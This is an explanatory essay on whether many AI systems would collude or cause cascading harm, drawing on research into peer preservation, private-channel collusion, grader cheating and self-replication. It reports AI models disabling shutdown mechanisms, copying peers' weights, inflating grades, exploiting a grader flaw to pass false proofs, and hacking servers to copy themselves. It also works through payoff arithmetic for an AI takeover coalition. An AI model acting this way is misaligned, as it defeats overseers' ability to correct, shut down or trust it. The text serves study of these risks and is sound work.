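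*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models one form this influence could take. In the model, some AI instances spend part of their resources helping people, while others spend everything on copying themselves and so multiply faster in normal times. But instances that share weights and infrastructure can all fail together, and people then choose which to restore. If people favour the helpful ones, helping acts as insurance against such failures, and over many generations a line that helps people can outgrow one that doesn't.

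The insurance is worthless if people can't identify the systems that helped them, or if the systems can restore themselves. People also have an incentive to let others identify the helpful systems, since everyone shares the benefits. Even if some helpful behaviour survives, it may be too little to keep humanity alive. These results come from a mathematical model, not from observations of real AI systems, but they explain why people's influence over a population of AI systems might not last.

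Trying to create a single dominant system also has dangers. An American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and China might start a war to prevent the monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also doubt that rivals would allow such a monopoly, and favour deterrence between several powers. The risk of dictatorship is a serious drawback of any plan to make one system dominant, even an aligned one.

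### What people could lose

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry most about wars between AI systems, in which humanity could become a "civilian casualty" even if many of the systems were aligned. They still tentatively prefer several systems, provided that lasting conflict is rare.

Several systems are safer than one only if their total risk of disaster is lower than the chance that the single system is misaligned. The case for having several therefore weakens as people get better at alignment. If a single system has a 10% chance of being aligned, several systems would be safer even with an 80% risk of disaster. If that chance is 95%, several systems would be safer only if their total risk is below 5%.

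People also take the gamble on a single system only once, whereas a balance between several has to hold every year. If the risk of a ruinous war is 2% each year, humanity has a 36% chance of avoiding one for 50 years. After about 114 years, that chance falls below the 10% that the single system offered. A defender of multipolarity can answer that the annual risk could fall as people and aligned systems make treaties and improve defences. A lost gamble on one dominant system would leave no time to do this.

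Competition could also lead developers to cut corners on safety. Beren replies that the pressure is worst when everyone expects a single winner. If several systems can survive, a developer who finishes a few months late loses only some market share. This eases the pressure only if developers and governments believe it. If more groups had powerful systems, more of them would also be able to attempt a devastating biological or cyber attack. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists this danger first, even though the post is sympathetic to having many systems.

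Systems that are safe individually may also be unsafe as a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of nine agents (one manager and eight programmers), all running on the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases but set a budget too small to allow this, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

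With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models didn't always do worse in teams. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models.

Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's. Having them review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable fix was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with the power to change anyone's work.

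The agents in this experiment were cooperating copies of one model, so the results can't show how rival superintelligences would behave. The results do cast doubt on the ten-percent arithmetic, which treats alignment as something each system has or lacks on its own. Ten systems could each pass every safety test alone and still cause harm together. The remedy also gives one agent authority over the rest, which reduces the independence that makes having several systems attractive.

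Groups can also fail because their members are too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to divide themselves between services with limited capacity. When all nine received the same random number, too many made the same choice and capacity went unused. Giving them different numbers reduced the waste, although the agents chose each service about as often overall as before. Some coordination failures may therefore have simple solutions. But in *Worse Together* (2026), separate agents for each user often did worse than a single coordinator for many different reasons, including unfinished work and requests that never reached the right agent.

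### Systems designed as if they were alone

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, June 2026) traces such failures to the way developers build AI. Developers usually train a system on past data and test it against benchmarks that don't react to it. Once the system is in use, people and other AI systems change their behaviour in response, and the patterns it learned may no longer hold.

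In one hypothetical example, AI booking agents in San Francisco in 2027 make fake restaurant reservations to secure the best tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems treat the fake bookings as real demand. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every system has pursued its objective perfectly.

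In the Markov decision processes used in the power-seeking theorems, action a takes the agent from state s to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). If others adapt to the agent's policy π, that probability also depends on π. A policy that was best in training can then do badly in use, and the more aggressively it exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change that pattern.

A sufficiently intelligent system might predict these reactions. Trivedi and colleagues argue that it would have no past data on a situation that its own arrival had created, and that others might change their behaviour because they knew it was predicting them. They add that people may refuse to accept decisions they had no part in, however accurate the predictions. These are good reasons to expect mistakes, but people also cooperate without predicting one another perfectly. The paper contains arguments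 and examples, but no experiment comparing systems of different designs.

Bostrom and others have argued that one well-aligned system would be easier to oversee than many interacting ones. Trivedi and colleagues reply that even a single system would have to deal with people, institutions and simpler algorithms that respond to it. And if its alignment were slightly wrong, no other system would be there to limit the damage.

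Trivedi and colleagues also doubt that competition alone will produce cooperative systems. Cooperation tends to evolve when the same partners meet repeatedly, recognise each other and can punish cheating. AI systems may deal with each other anonymously, and an owner can retrain a system or run it through a shell company to escape a bad reputation. They propose testing systems against others that adapt to them, and building rules for bidding, communication and reputation into the markets where systems meet. If developers don't do this, adding more systems could cause more disruption instead of protecting people better.

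## Whether many AI systems would act together

A world with several powerful AI systems stays multipolar only as long as the systems act separately. If they collude, meaning they cooperate against the interests or instructions of the people they work for, people lose most of the benefits of having several. People then have no rival system to side with, and a system whose job is to check another's work may cover for it instead. Systems that share an aim and can coordinate count as one actor by the test in the first section, even if ten companies built them.

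Collusion could also bring about a takeover without any system getting ahead of the rest. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the leading system has to attack before its rivals can defend themselves. A coalition doesn't have to defeat its own members, so ten evenly matched systems might be able to take over together even if none of them could alone. They might later turn against each other, but by then people would have no say in what happened.

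### Drexler's argument and the problem of copies

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that people can readily prevent even superintelligent systems from colluding. He pictured AI as a large collection of services that each do a limited job. People could ask several systems to design a factory and ask others to look for flaws in the designs. One system that reported a dangerous flaw could be enough to stop a design, so collusion would succeed only if every system able to expose the flaw concealed it.

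Developers also control many of the conditions that make collusion easy or hard, and they don't need to trust any particular system to do so. On Drexler's account, collusion is harder when there are many systems with different knowledge and tasks, when the systems can't build trust through repeated dealings, and when people reward them for exposing one another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thinks this approach would fail with very advanced systems. In the 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argued that such systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, and could then behave like a single agent even if people tried to play them off against each other. Nobody has shown that one AI can read another's intentions reliably enough to do this. If it is possible, systems could trust each other without any shared history, and Drexler's safeguards would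 be much weaker.

Copies with the same goal don't need this ability, because none of them gains anything by cheating the others. This is the strongest argument for expecting collusion, but it doesn't apply to copies that each care only about their own survival.

Drexler's argument is about what people could build, but developers often build something else. Running many instances of one model is simpler than assembling a diverse group, and most of the experiments described below used instances of a single model. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that misalignment arising while agents work might also be correlated across instances. Companies may well be able to avoid collusion, but only if they accept the extra cost and inconvenience.

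### When joining a coalition pays

The inequality from the section on power-seeking can show how much shared goals matter. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI system, a failed attempt is worth 0, and cooperating with people is worth 5. If the system has a 2% chance of succeeding alone, an attempt is worth only 2 on average, so it cooperates.

Now suppose ten such systems would have a 60% chance of succeeding together. If they have different goals, they have to divide the gains. Success is then worth 10 to each of them and the attempt is worth 6, so joining is barely better than cooperating. If the ten are copies that share one goal, success gives each copy the full gain, so each values the attempt at 60.

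The 60% figure depends on the systems adding to one another's strengths. If they made ten separate attempts, each with an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be only 18%. To do much better, they would have to complement one another, as they might if one handled a bank's payments and another guarded its network. With an 18% chance of success, joining would be worth 1.8 to each of the ten different systems, too little to justify it, but 18 to each of the copies, which would be enough.

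The copies' advantage shrinks if each copy's ordinary work adds to the shared goal. The example assumes that the goal gains 5 in total when all ten copies cooperate with people. If each copy adds 5 instead, they can achieve 50 by working honestly, and an attempt worth 60 makes sense only if its chance of success is above 50%, the same threshold as for ten systems with different goals. So what people offer in return for honest work matters even when the copies agree about everything.

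### Trust, traps and informers

A coalition could also fail because its members have doubts. The table shows how much doubt a member could have and still prefer to join, using the original values (6 or 60 for joining and 5 for cooperating). It covers one doubt at a time and assumes that an exposed plot is worth nothing to its members.

| Source of doubt | Ten systems with different goals refuse if | Ten copies with one goal refuse if |
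|---|---|---|
| The attempt might fail | its chance of success is below 50% | its chance of success is below 5% |
| Each of the nine other members might inform people | the chance for each is above 2% | the chance for each is above 24% |
| The others might keep a member's share after winning | the chance is above 17% | (no shares to keep) |
| The invitation might be a trap set by people | the chance is above 17% | the chance is above 92% |

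Informers are so damaging because every member added to strengthen a coalition also raises the risk that one will inform. If each of the nine others has a 2% chance of informing, the chance that at least one will is 17%. The plotters have to approach possible members before they know who would refuse, so they run much of this risk before they have gained any strength.

People can make joining a conspiracy riskier by sending systems fake invitations. Because people control much of what a system sees, it may be unable to tell a real conspirator from a test, which gives it a reason to report every invitation. People can also reward informers. For one of the ten different systems, any reward worth more than 6 is better than joining. A copy that shares the others' goal would need a reward worth more than 60, and the reward would have to advance that goal. Either kind of system would have to believe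 that people would deliver the reward, a problem that Salib and Goldstein hoped to solve with enforceable contracts.

These calculations assume that each member decides independently, but copies that reason alike might all inform or all stay silent. In the extreme case, if each member has a 24% chance of informing, the whole group informs 24% of the time and otherwise nobody does, whatever the group's size. Adding members would then make the coalition stronger but no more likely to be exposed.

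### Whether models protect one another

Researchers have begun to test whether models protect one another. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study by computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. The researchers gave seven models jobs at a fictional AI company. Each model had to grade another model's work or manage the server that held the other model's weights, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent this. Each model learned about the other, and how well the two had worked together, from documents it found during the task.

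All seven models protected their peers to some degree, a behaviour the researchers call "peer preservation". Some inflated grades, some disabled the shutdown mechanism, and some copied the peer's weights to a different server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. The models protected even peers they had a bad history with, though less often.

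A peer's presence also affected how some models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time when it knew about a peer and 1% of the time when it didn't. Prompt wording explained much of the earlier evidence of self-preservation, but Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, told Kahn that her team's prompts didn't stress the task's importance.

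A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models again and found the same general pattern, in which models protected peers more if those peers had a better history. It confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals. Gemini 3 Flash, which had produced the original study's most striking figure, replicated worst, with results that differed by more than 20 points. When the original team ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same setup, it also got different results from those it had published, possibly because Google had changed the model.

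The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Across four models, the level of protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI. This counts against the idea that AI systems are loyal to their own kind. The models may be reluctant to harm a colleague, or acting out a familiar story about colleagues.

Models don't seem to protect their peers out of confusion. When Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, it nearly always acknowledged in its written reasoning that this conflicted with its instructions, and gave a justification. Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family tended to protect peers less than smaller ones did, although the decline was uneven. Further training may not remove the tendency. In one small model, OLMo-3-7B, the combined rate of four kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed over three stages of training (16.3,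 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points), but copying weights became less common and behaving well only under observation became more common.

The model that gave the grade acted alone, and its peer neither asked for help nor promised anything in return, so none of this amounts to a coalition. But the results are still a problem for Drexler's proposal, which needs systems that will expose one another's faults, because a critic that inflates grades out of kindness can let a dangerous system through just as a conspirator would.

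### What agents do with a private channel

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that could coordinate directly. The agents had to do a job together, such as arranging hospital transfers, assigning software tasks or scheduling meetings. In the main experiment, which covered 19 models, the researchers gave two ordinary agents a private channel without asking them to collude, and compared the results with those of groups that had only a public channel.

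To measure collusion in actions, they calculated each agent's "regret", which is how much better it could have done by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is then

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

If the pair's average regret is 0.1 and everyone else's is 0.3, the pair has an advantage of 0.2. Another model rated the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

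With a private channel, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but the rating for collusive messages rose by a point or more in only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, both counts were 15. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have some tendency to collude without prompting.

The count of 11 is weak evidence for this. If the channel had no real effect, random variation would still raise the pair's advantage in about half the models, and 19 coin tosses produce at least 11 heads about 32% of the time. They produce at least 15 heads less than 1% of the time, so the evidence that telling agents to collude has an effect is much stronger. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of the extra room from that of secrecy. One of their examples of unprompted collusion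 is a message in which an agent simply tells its partner which task it is taking so that they don't both do it.

Even agents instructed to collude often agreed on a plan in their messages and then chose actions that didn't carry it out, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In the hospital task, colluding pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved their aims, while agents from ordinary departments had less power to affect the outcome. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

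*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would choose to collude. Four agents played either a bluffing card game or a game about harvesting apples and keeping a shared river clean. The researchers offered one agent a secret way to message a partner, or secret advice for the two of them, and said outright that this help was unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse, or it could accept and choose a partner, who could also refuse.

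Ten of the 12 models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time, but were much more willing to accept when a neutral description left out the unfairness.

| Model | Offer described as unfair | Secret messages, neutral description | Secret advice, neutral description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 49% |

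Newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern. A model that turns down an offer labelled as unfair may therefore be reacting to the label, which a real conspirator probably wouldn't supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused two tools that were openly available to every player, so fairness alone doesn't explain its refusals.

The experiment does support one of Drexler's points, that an unwilling partner can prevent an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted the secret advice every time but chose Claude as its partner in 97% of cases. Claude always refused, so only 3% of the offers to GPT-4.1 led to an alliance. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually chose GPT-4.1, and 97% of the offers to Gemini led to an alliance. Refusals like Claude's might therefore not keep preventing alliances if agents learned which partners were likely to agree.

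Instructions to win explain part of the result. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of secret advice fell from 100% to 14%, though it still accepted every offer of secret messages. The eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, didn't change their answers. These were games, however, and the aim of one is to deceive the other players. The researchers also gave the agents the means to collude, and the victims were other AI players. An agent that accepts an unfair advantage in a game might still refuse to join a plot against its users.

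### A hundred research agents and a way to cheat

In a 2026 Google DeepMind study, some agents broke the rules and others found out. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, researchers asked 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures and instructed them not to cheat. The agents could talk on a public board or in private messages, and every proof that passed an automatic grader went into a shared library.

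In just under an hour the agents solved 37 of the problems honestly. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader that allowed false proofs to pass. Other agents found these proofs in the library and copied the method, and within half an hour the grader had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved.

The 100 agents had the same weights and the same rules, but they behaved in very different ways:

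| Behaviour | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitation | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Objected or tried to expose the cheating | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

Competition pushed some of the hesitant agents into cheating. Clark (*Import AI 472*, 2026) explains that each problem left the pool as soon as any agent got a proof accepted, so honest agents wasted effort on problems that cheating agents then took. Some also saw false proofs go unpunished and decided that the warning against cheating was a bluff.

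The objectors warned other agents, filed bug reports and proposed fixes to the grader. One declared a boycott until the organisers restored integrity. None of this stopped the cheating, because nobody monitored the channel for complaints during the run, and the agents had no way to remove false proofs or punish those who cheated.

Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, 24 objected to it, which is good evidence that copies don't automatically take one another's side. If each member of a ten-agent plot had even a 24% chance of exposing it, and the members decided independently, the plot would have a 6% chance of staying secret. The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs.

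But the cheats were competing with one another for credit, so they weren't a coalition either. Their method spread because others could copy it, not because anyone had agreed on a plan. The objectors were also losing problems to the cheats, so they had a reason to complain that they wouldn't have had in a plot that benefited every member. At least one of them suspected that the exercise was a test of its alignment.

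The study also complicates the advice to keep agents apart. The shared library spread the cheating, but it also let honest agents discover it, and the message board let them warn others. Without these channels, honest agents would have had more trouble finding and exposing the false proofs. The 24 objectors' complaints would have been far more useful if someone had been reading them. Agents may also create their own channels, as OpenAI's did in 2026. The DeepMind researchers recommend open channels that people can audit, along with rules and graduated penalties that agents can help enforce.

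### Groups that fail without colluding

Having several AI systems can also fail to protect people when none of the systems is colluding. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but less aligned. Srinivasan and colleagues then investigated the cause, using the sepsis treatment experiments described in the previous section and tasks that involved recommending news articles and writing consulting proposals.

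On the sepsis task, treating a patient cost $4,000, and the budget allowed an average of $1,000 per patient. To catch 95% of cases, a program had to treat at least 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis in the 100-patient test. Those treatments alone would cost $1,080 per patient, averaged over all 100, which exceeded the budget. A single agent had to deal with this conflict directly, but a team that divided the work into eight parts could overlook it.

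In the basic version of the team, the eight programmers could not message one another, and every agent was working towards the same goals. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a much better explanation for the harm than conspiracy.

People usually want an agent to stay within its assignment, and with good reason, since an agent that freely exceeds its authority could be dangerous. But if nine agents all stay within their assignments, there may be nobody responsible for the overall result. This helps explain why giving one agent explicit authority over safety worked better than asking all the agents to review one another's work.

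Better communication had mixed effects. On the sepsis task, a group chat partly closed the gap for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, the two most capable models. Srinivasan and colleagues also compared the teams with a single agent whose instructions included a reminder about safety, to check that the safety lead and written requirements did more than provide such a reminder. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams that mix models from different companies might behave differently.

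*Worse Together* examines agents that work for different people. In one of its tests, between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to complete a queue of jobs overnight. The agents share a budget for AI use that is too small for all the jobs, and each researcher describes the deadlines and consequences of only their own jobs. To use the budget well, the agents have to work out whose jobs matter most. A single coordinator has an advantage because it receives every request and can compare them.

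Agents that fail to coordinate can also leave some users with much less than others, even when no agent intends to exclude anyone. The researchers measured this inequality with the Jain index, which for four users ranges from 0.25, when only one benefits, to 1, when all benefit equally. Claude Opus 5 spread the benefits more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models.

Similar agents may also make the same choice without agreeing to. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning led agents to keep avoiding a road even though this left the group worse off. An observer who saw only their choices might mistake this for coordination.

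These failures are some reassurance about collusion, because a takeover by many systems would require much better teamwork than dividing a budget. Anthropic describes agents as good at using one another like tools, with clear requests and results, but still poor at dealing with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A coalition of different systems would need to deal with such peers. Companies have strong commercial reasons to improve this skill, so the reassurance may be temporary.

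Some of the remedies also make collusion less necessary. If an operator replaces separate agents with one coordinator, the users may get better results, but the coordinator can misuse the budget without first persuading anyone else's agent to help.

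## What connections to infrastructure add

The harm AI systems can do depends on what they are connected to, whether they act alone or together. These connections differ in reach, dependence and coupling. Reach is what a system can act on. Dependence is how much people would lose by switching it off. Coupling is how easily a failure in one place causes failures elsewhere.

Suppose an AI runs the pumps for a city's water supply. It has reach because it can open and close valves. People depend on it if nobody on the staff remembers how to run the pumps by hand. The pumps are coupled to the power grid if they stop when the power goes out, and that coupling would exist with or without an AI.

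### From a sealed machine to physical equipment

A system on a machine with no network connection can affect the world only through the people who read its output. It could deceive them, or write code with a hidden flaw that someone might run elsewhere. But a machine that seems isolated may still be connected. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a blog post by the security company Sophos, describes an Anthropic evaluation in which a live software package was published on a public registry and reached 15 systems. OpenAI's agents also escaped a test environment before they breached Hugging Face.

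With internet access, a system can quickly send messages, look for poorly protected computers and work with agents elsewhere. An FBI bulletin quoted in Sunnucks's *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware* describes human criminals using an AI tool called ARTEX, which in some cases took them from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Passwords, software updates and monitoring are still obstacles. Derek Banks, a security researcher quoted in SC Media's *Trump pushes back on Anthropic CEO's call for an AI slowdown*, says AI agents have so far used the same kinds of attack as people, only faster and on a larger scale. That is reassuring for organisations with good defences, but schools, hospitals and water treatment plants can take years to fix their software.

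A system with money could rent computers instead of breaking into them, buy stolen passwords or pay people to run errands. Banks check identities and freeze suspicious accounts, and an owner can set a spending limit. Cryptocurrency avoids some of these checks, but the system still has to earn or steal it, and theft tends to attract attention.

Access to outside computing power changes who can switch an AI system off. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, describes how an AI might arrange to run on a cloud provider's chips, where its developer could no longer unplug it. The cloud provider still could, if it noticed. The system would also need a copy of its own weights, which leading companies guard closely.

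It might be easier for a system to use its developer's chips without permission. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded in a report that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside AI companies, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Such a deployment would give a system more freedom to act, but the company could still turn off the hardware once it found the deployment.

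Control of physical equipment is the hardest to get and to keep. In December 2015 hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored the power within hours, largely by operating the switches by hand. An AI with the right credentials could do something similar, but running a grid for its own purposes would take lasting control, fuel, spare parts and someone to do repairs. This is why the AI in the scenario "AI 2027" waits until it has robots before it attacks people.

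### Whether models can copy themselves

A system that can copy itself to new computers can extend its reach without anyone giving it more access. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working copy (the weights, application code and the software needed to run them) on other machines without human supervision.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told AI agents to break into a server and install a working model on it. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%, as did Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy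 in 15% of the total.

The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. In one demonstration, a Qwen model in Canada copied itself to the United States, and the copies spread to Finland and then India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

The servers were easy targets, each with one deliberate weakness and no further defences. Because the agents were following instructions, the experiment measured whether models could replicate, not whether they would choose to. A separate study of an AI worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer without help, produced similar figures. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time using ready-made tools.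 Together these give a success rate of about 37%.

A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. When Air and colleagues left the agents to launch each further step themselves, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs (about 6%). At that rate, each copy would have to attack 16 equally weak servers, on average, to produce one successor. At a 33% success rate, it would have to attack only about three. Well-defended servers would lower the rate, but the internet has many badly defended ones.

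Computing power is a more serious obstacle. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Gulf News that evidence that models could replicate on other systems would make fears of a takeover more realistic, but that the smartest models need huge data centres. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, tried to show how a smaller model might avoid this problem in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reported that fifteen cheap Android TV boxes working together could run a larger model slowly.

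Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 completed the whole sequence in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. But The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) points out that the test left out some security measures and the experiments didn't show a model spreading through commercial data centres.

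Zhou and Freeman estimate that such a population might take days to double. For comparison, Kimwolf was an ordinary network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices. Growing from one device to that size takes about 21 doublings, or roughly two months if each takes three days. If every copy needed 15 devices, a network as large as Kimwolf could run about 120,000 slow copies. Growth would stop much sooner if owners and internet providers cleaned up devices faster than the copies took them over.

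Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, accused Anthropic of "vendor exaggeration" in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. He said that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because there may be no single place to shut down a program that runs on many devices. Both points are reasonable. The experiments make a slow and persistent nuisance plausible, and they weaken the claim that every dangerous model needs a data centre. They don't show that a model capable of defeating strong defences could run on a television.

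Some agents might spread without copying the model they run on. *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents that copy themselves but continue to use a commercial model over the internet. Such agents need almost no computing power of their own, but the company that runs the model can cut them off.

### Amodei's warning about the internet

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked devices under common control. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware quotes the passage in *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*.

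Amodei started from the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident. For a swarm to hack the whole internet, models would have to keep improving quickly, and the swarm would have to behave the same way outside a hacking test. It would also have to find enough computing power, break into very different kinds of equipment and keep control of that equipment while defenders respond. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Amodei gave few details of how this would happen, and that OpenAI had turned off the safety classifiers for its test.

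The critics' best argument is that the internet's equipment is so varied. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, notes in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that millions of routers come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems, so there is no central switch. An agent that can work out how unfamiliar devices operate would weaken this defence, but it would still have to repeat the work for each kind of device, and some kinds have few serious weaknesses.

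Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, adds that an AI swarm has running costs that an ordinary botnet doesn't. If it uses a commercial model, the provider can watch it and cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, someone has to supply the computing power. Lee calls this "a clear leash", though these constraints would weaken if small models running on stolen devices became good enough.

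Neither argument rules out severe damage. The internet is less varied than it looks, because many organisations buy the same software. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents could have a global impact by compromising a few widely used suppliers, and that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage. In SC Media, the security executive Diana Kelley called a takeover of the whole internet "a huge leap", but thought it credible that poorly controlled agents could run large botnets. Amodei's estimate of the damage is therefore easier to defend than his description of how it would happen.

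Even if a swarm of AI systems controlled most of the world's computers for a week, people would still control the power stations and the armies, and they could still unplug the machines. To take over, the swarm would have to turn disruption into lasting control, and none of the experiments on self-replication tests whether it could.

### How failures spread without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The crashes still grounded flights, disrupted hospitals and knocked some banks and broadcasters offline. Staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took days.

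CrowdStrike's faulty update caused widespread damage, although no AI was involved and nobody meant any harm. Perrow's theory of normal accidents explains why a small mistake could do so much damage. In what he called a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and no easy way to pause or find a substitute. CrowdStrike sent the update to customers around the world at once, and their computers installed it automatically. If the company had first sent it to a few thousand machines and waited an hour, the mistake would not have reached most customers.

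Perrow also noticed a dilemma that makes such systems hard to run. They need central control because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, but they also need local control because they are so complex that only the people nearby can work out what has gone wrong. AI agents might ease the dilemma by diagnosing faults very quickly, but they would also speed up the system they were protecting.

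A simple model shows how coupling can turn a local fault into a general one. Imagine a large random network in which each node (a company, say, or a computer) has c links on average. When one node fails, each of its neighbours fails with probability t. Each failure then causes about c × t further failures. If c × t is below 1, the failures die out, after 1 / (1 − c × t) nodes on average, counting the one that failed first. If it is above 1, they can spread through a share S of the whole network, where

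S = 1 − e^(−c × t × S)

The table gives some results for a network with five links per node.

| Chance of passing on a failure (t) | c × t | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | Failures stop after 2 nodes on average |
| 0.18 | 0.9 | Failures stop after 10 nodes on average |
| 0.22 | 1.1 | Failures can reach 18% of the network |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | Failures can reach 58% of the network |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | Failures can reach 89% of the network |

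Even above the threshold, a single failure doesn't always spread widely. With t at 0.3, it has a 58% chance of starting a large cascade, and otherwise it stays small. A long run of minor incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially if new connections are gradually pushing the network towards the threshold. People can get back below the threshold without cutting every link. If they reduce the average from five links to three and leave t at 0.3, failures stop after about 10 nodes.

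Real networks are much less even, which makes them more fragile. Suppose 99% of nodes have 4 links and the other 1% have 104. The average is still 5, but a failure is far more likely to reach a node with many links, and that node can pass it to many others. Large cascades become possible once t, the chance that a failure passes along a link, is above about 0.04. With t at 0.1, which was harmless in the more even network, a cascade can reach about a tenth of the nodes. CrowdStrike resembled one of these hubs, though it had millions of links and almost every connected machine accepted its mistake.

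The model leaves out repair and assumes that failures spread at random. An attacker would aim for the hubs and try again if the first attempt failed, so a network that usually survives accidents may not survive an attack. But an AI that wants power has reason to be careful with cascades, because it needs electricity and working data centres and can't easily control where a blackout stops. Coupling therefore makes a catastrophe more likely without necessarily helping any system to take over.

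### The outages of November 2026

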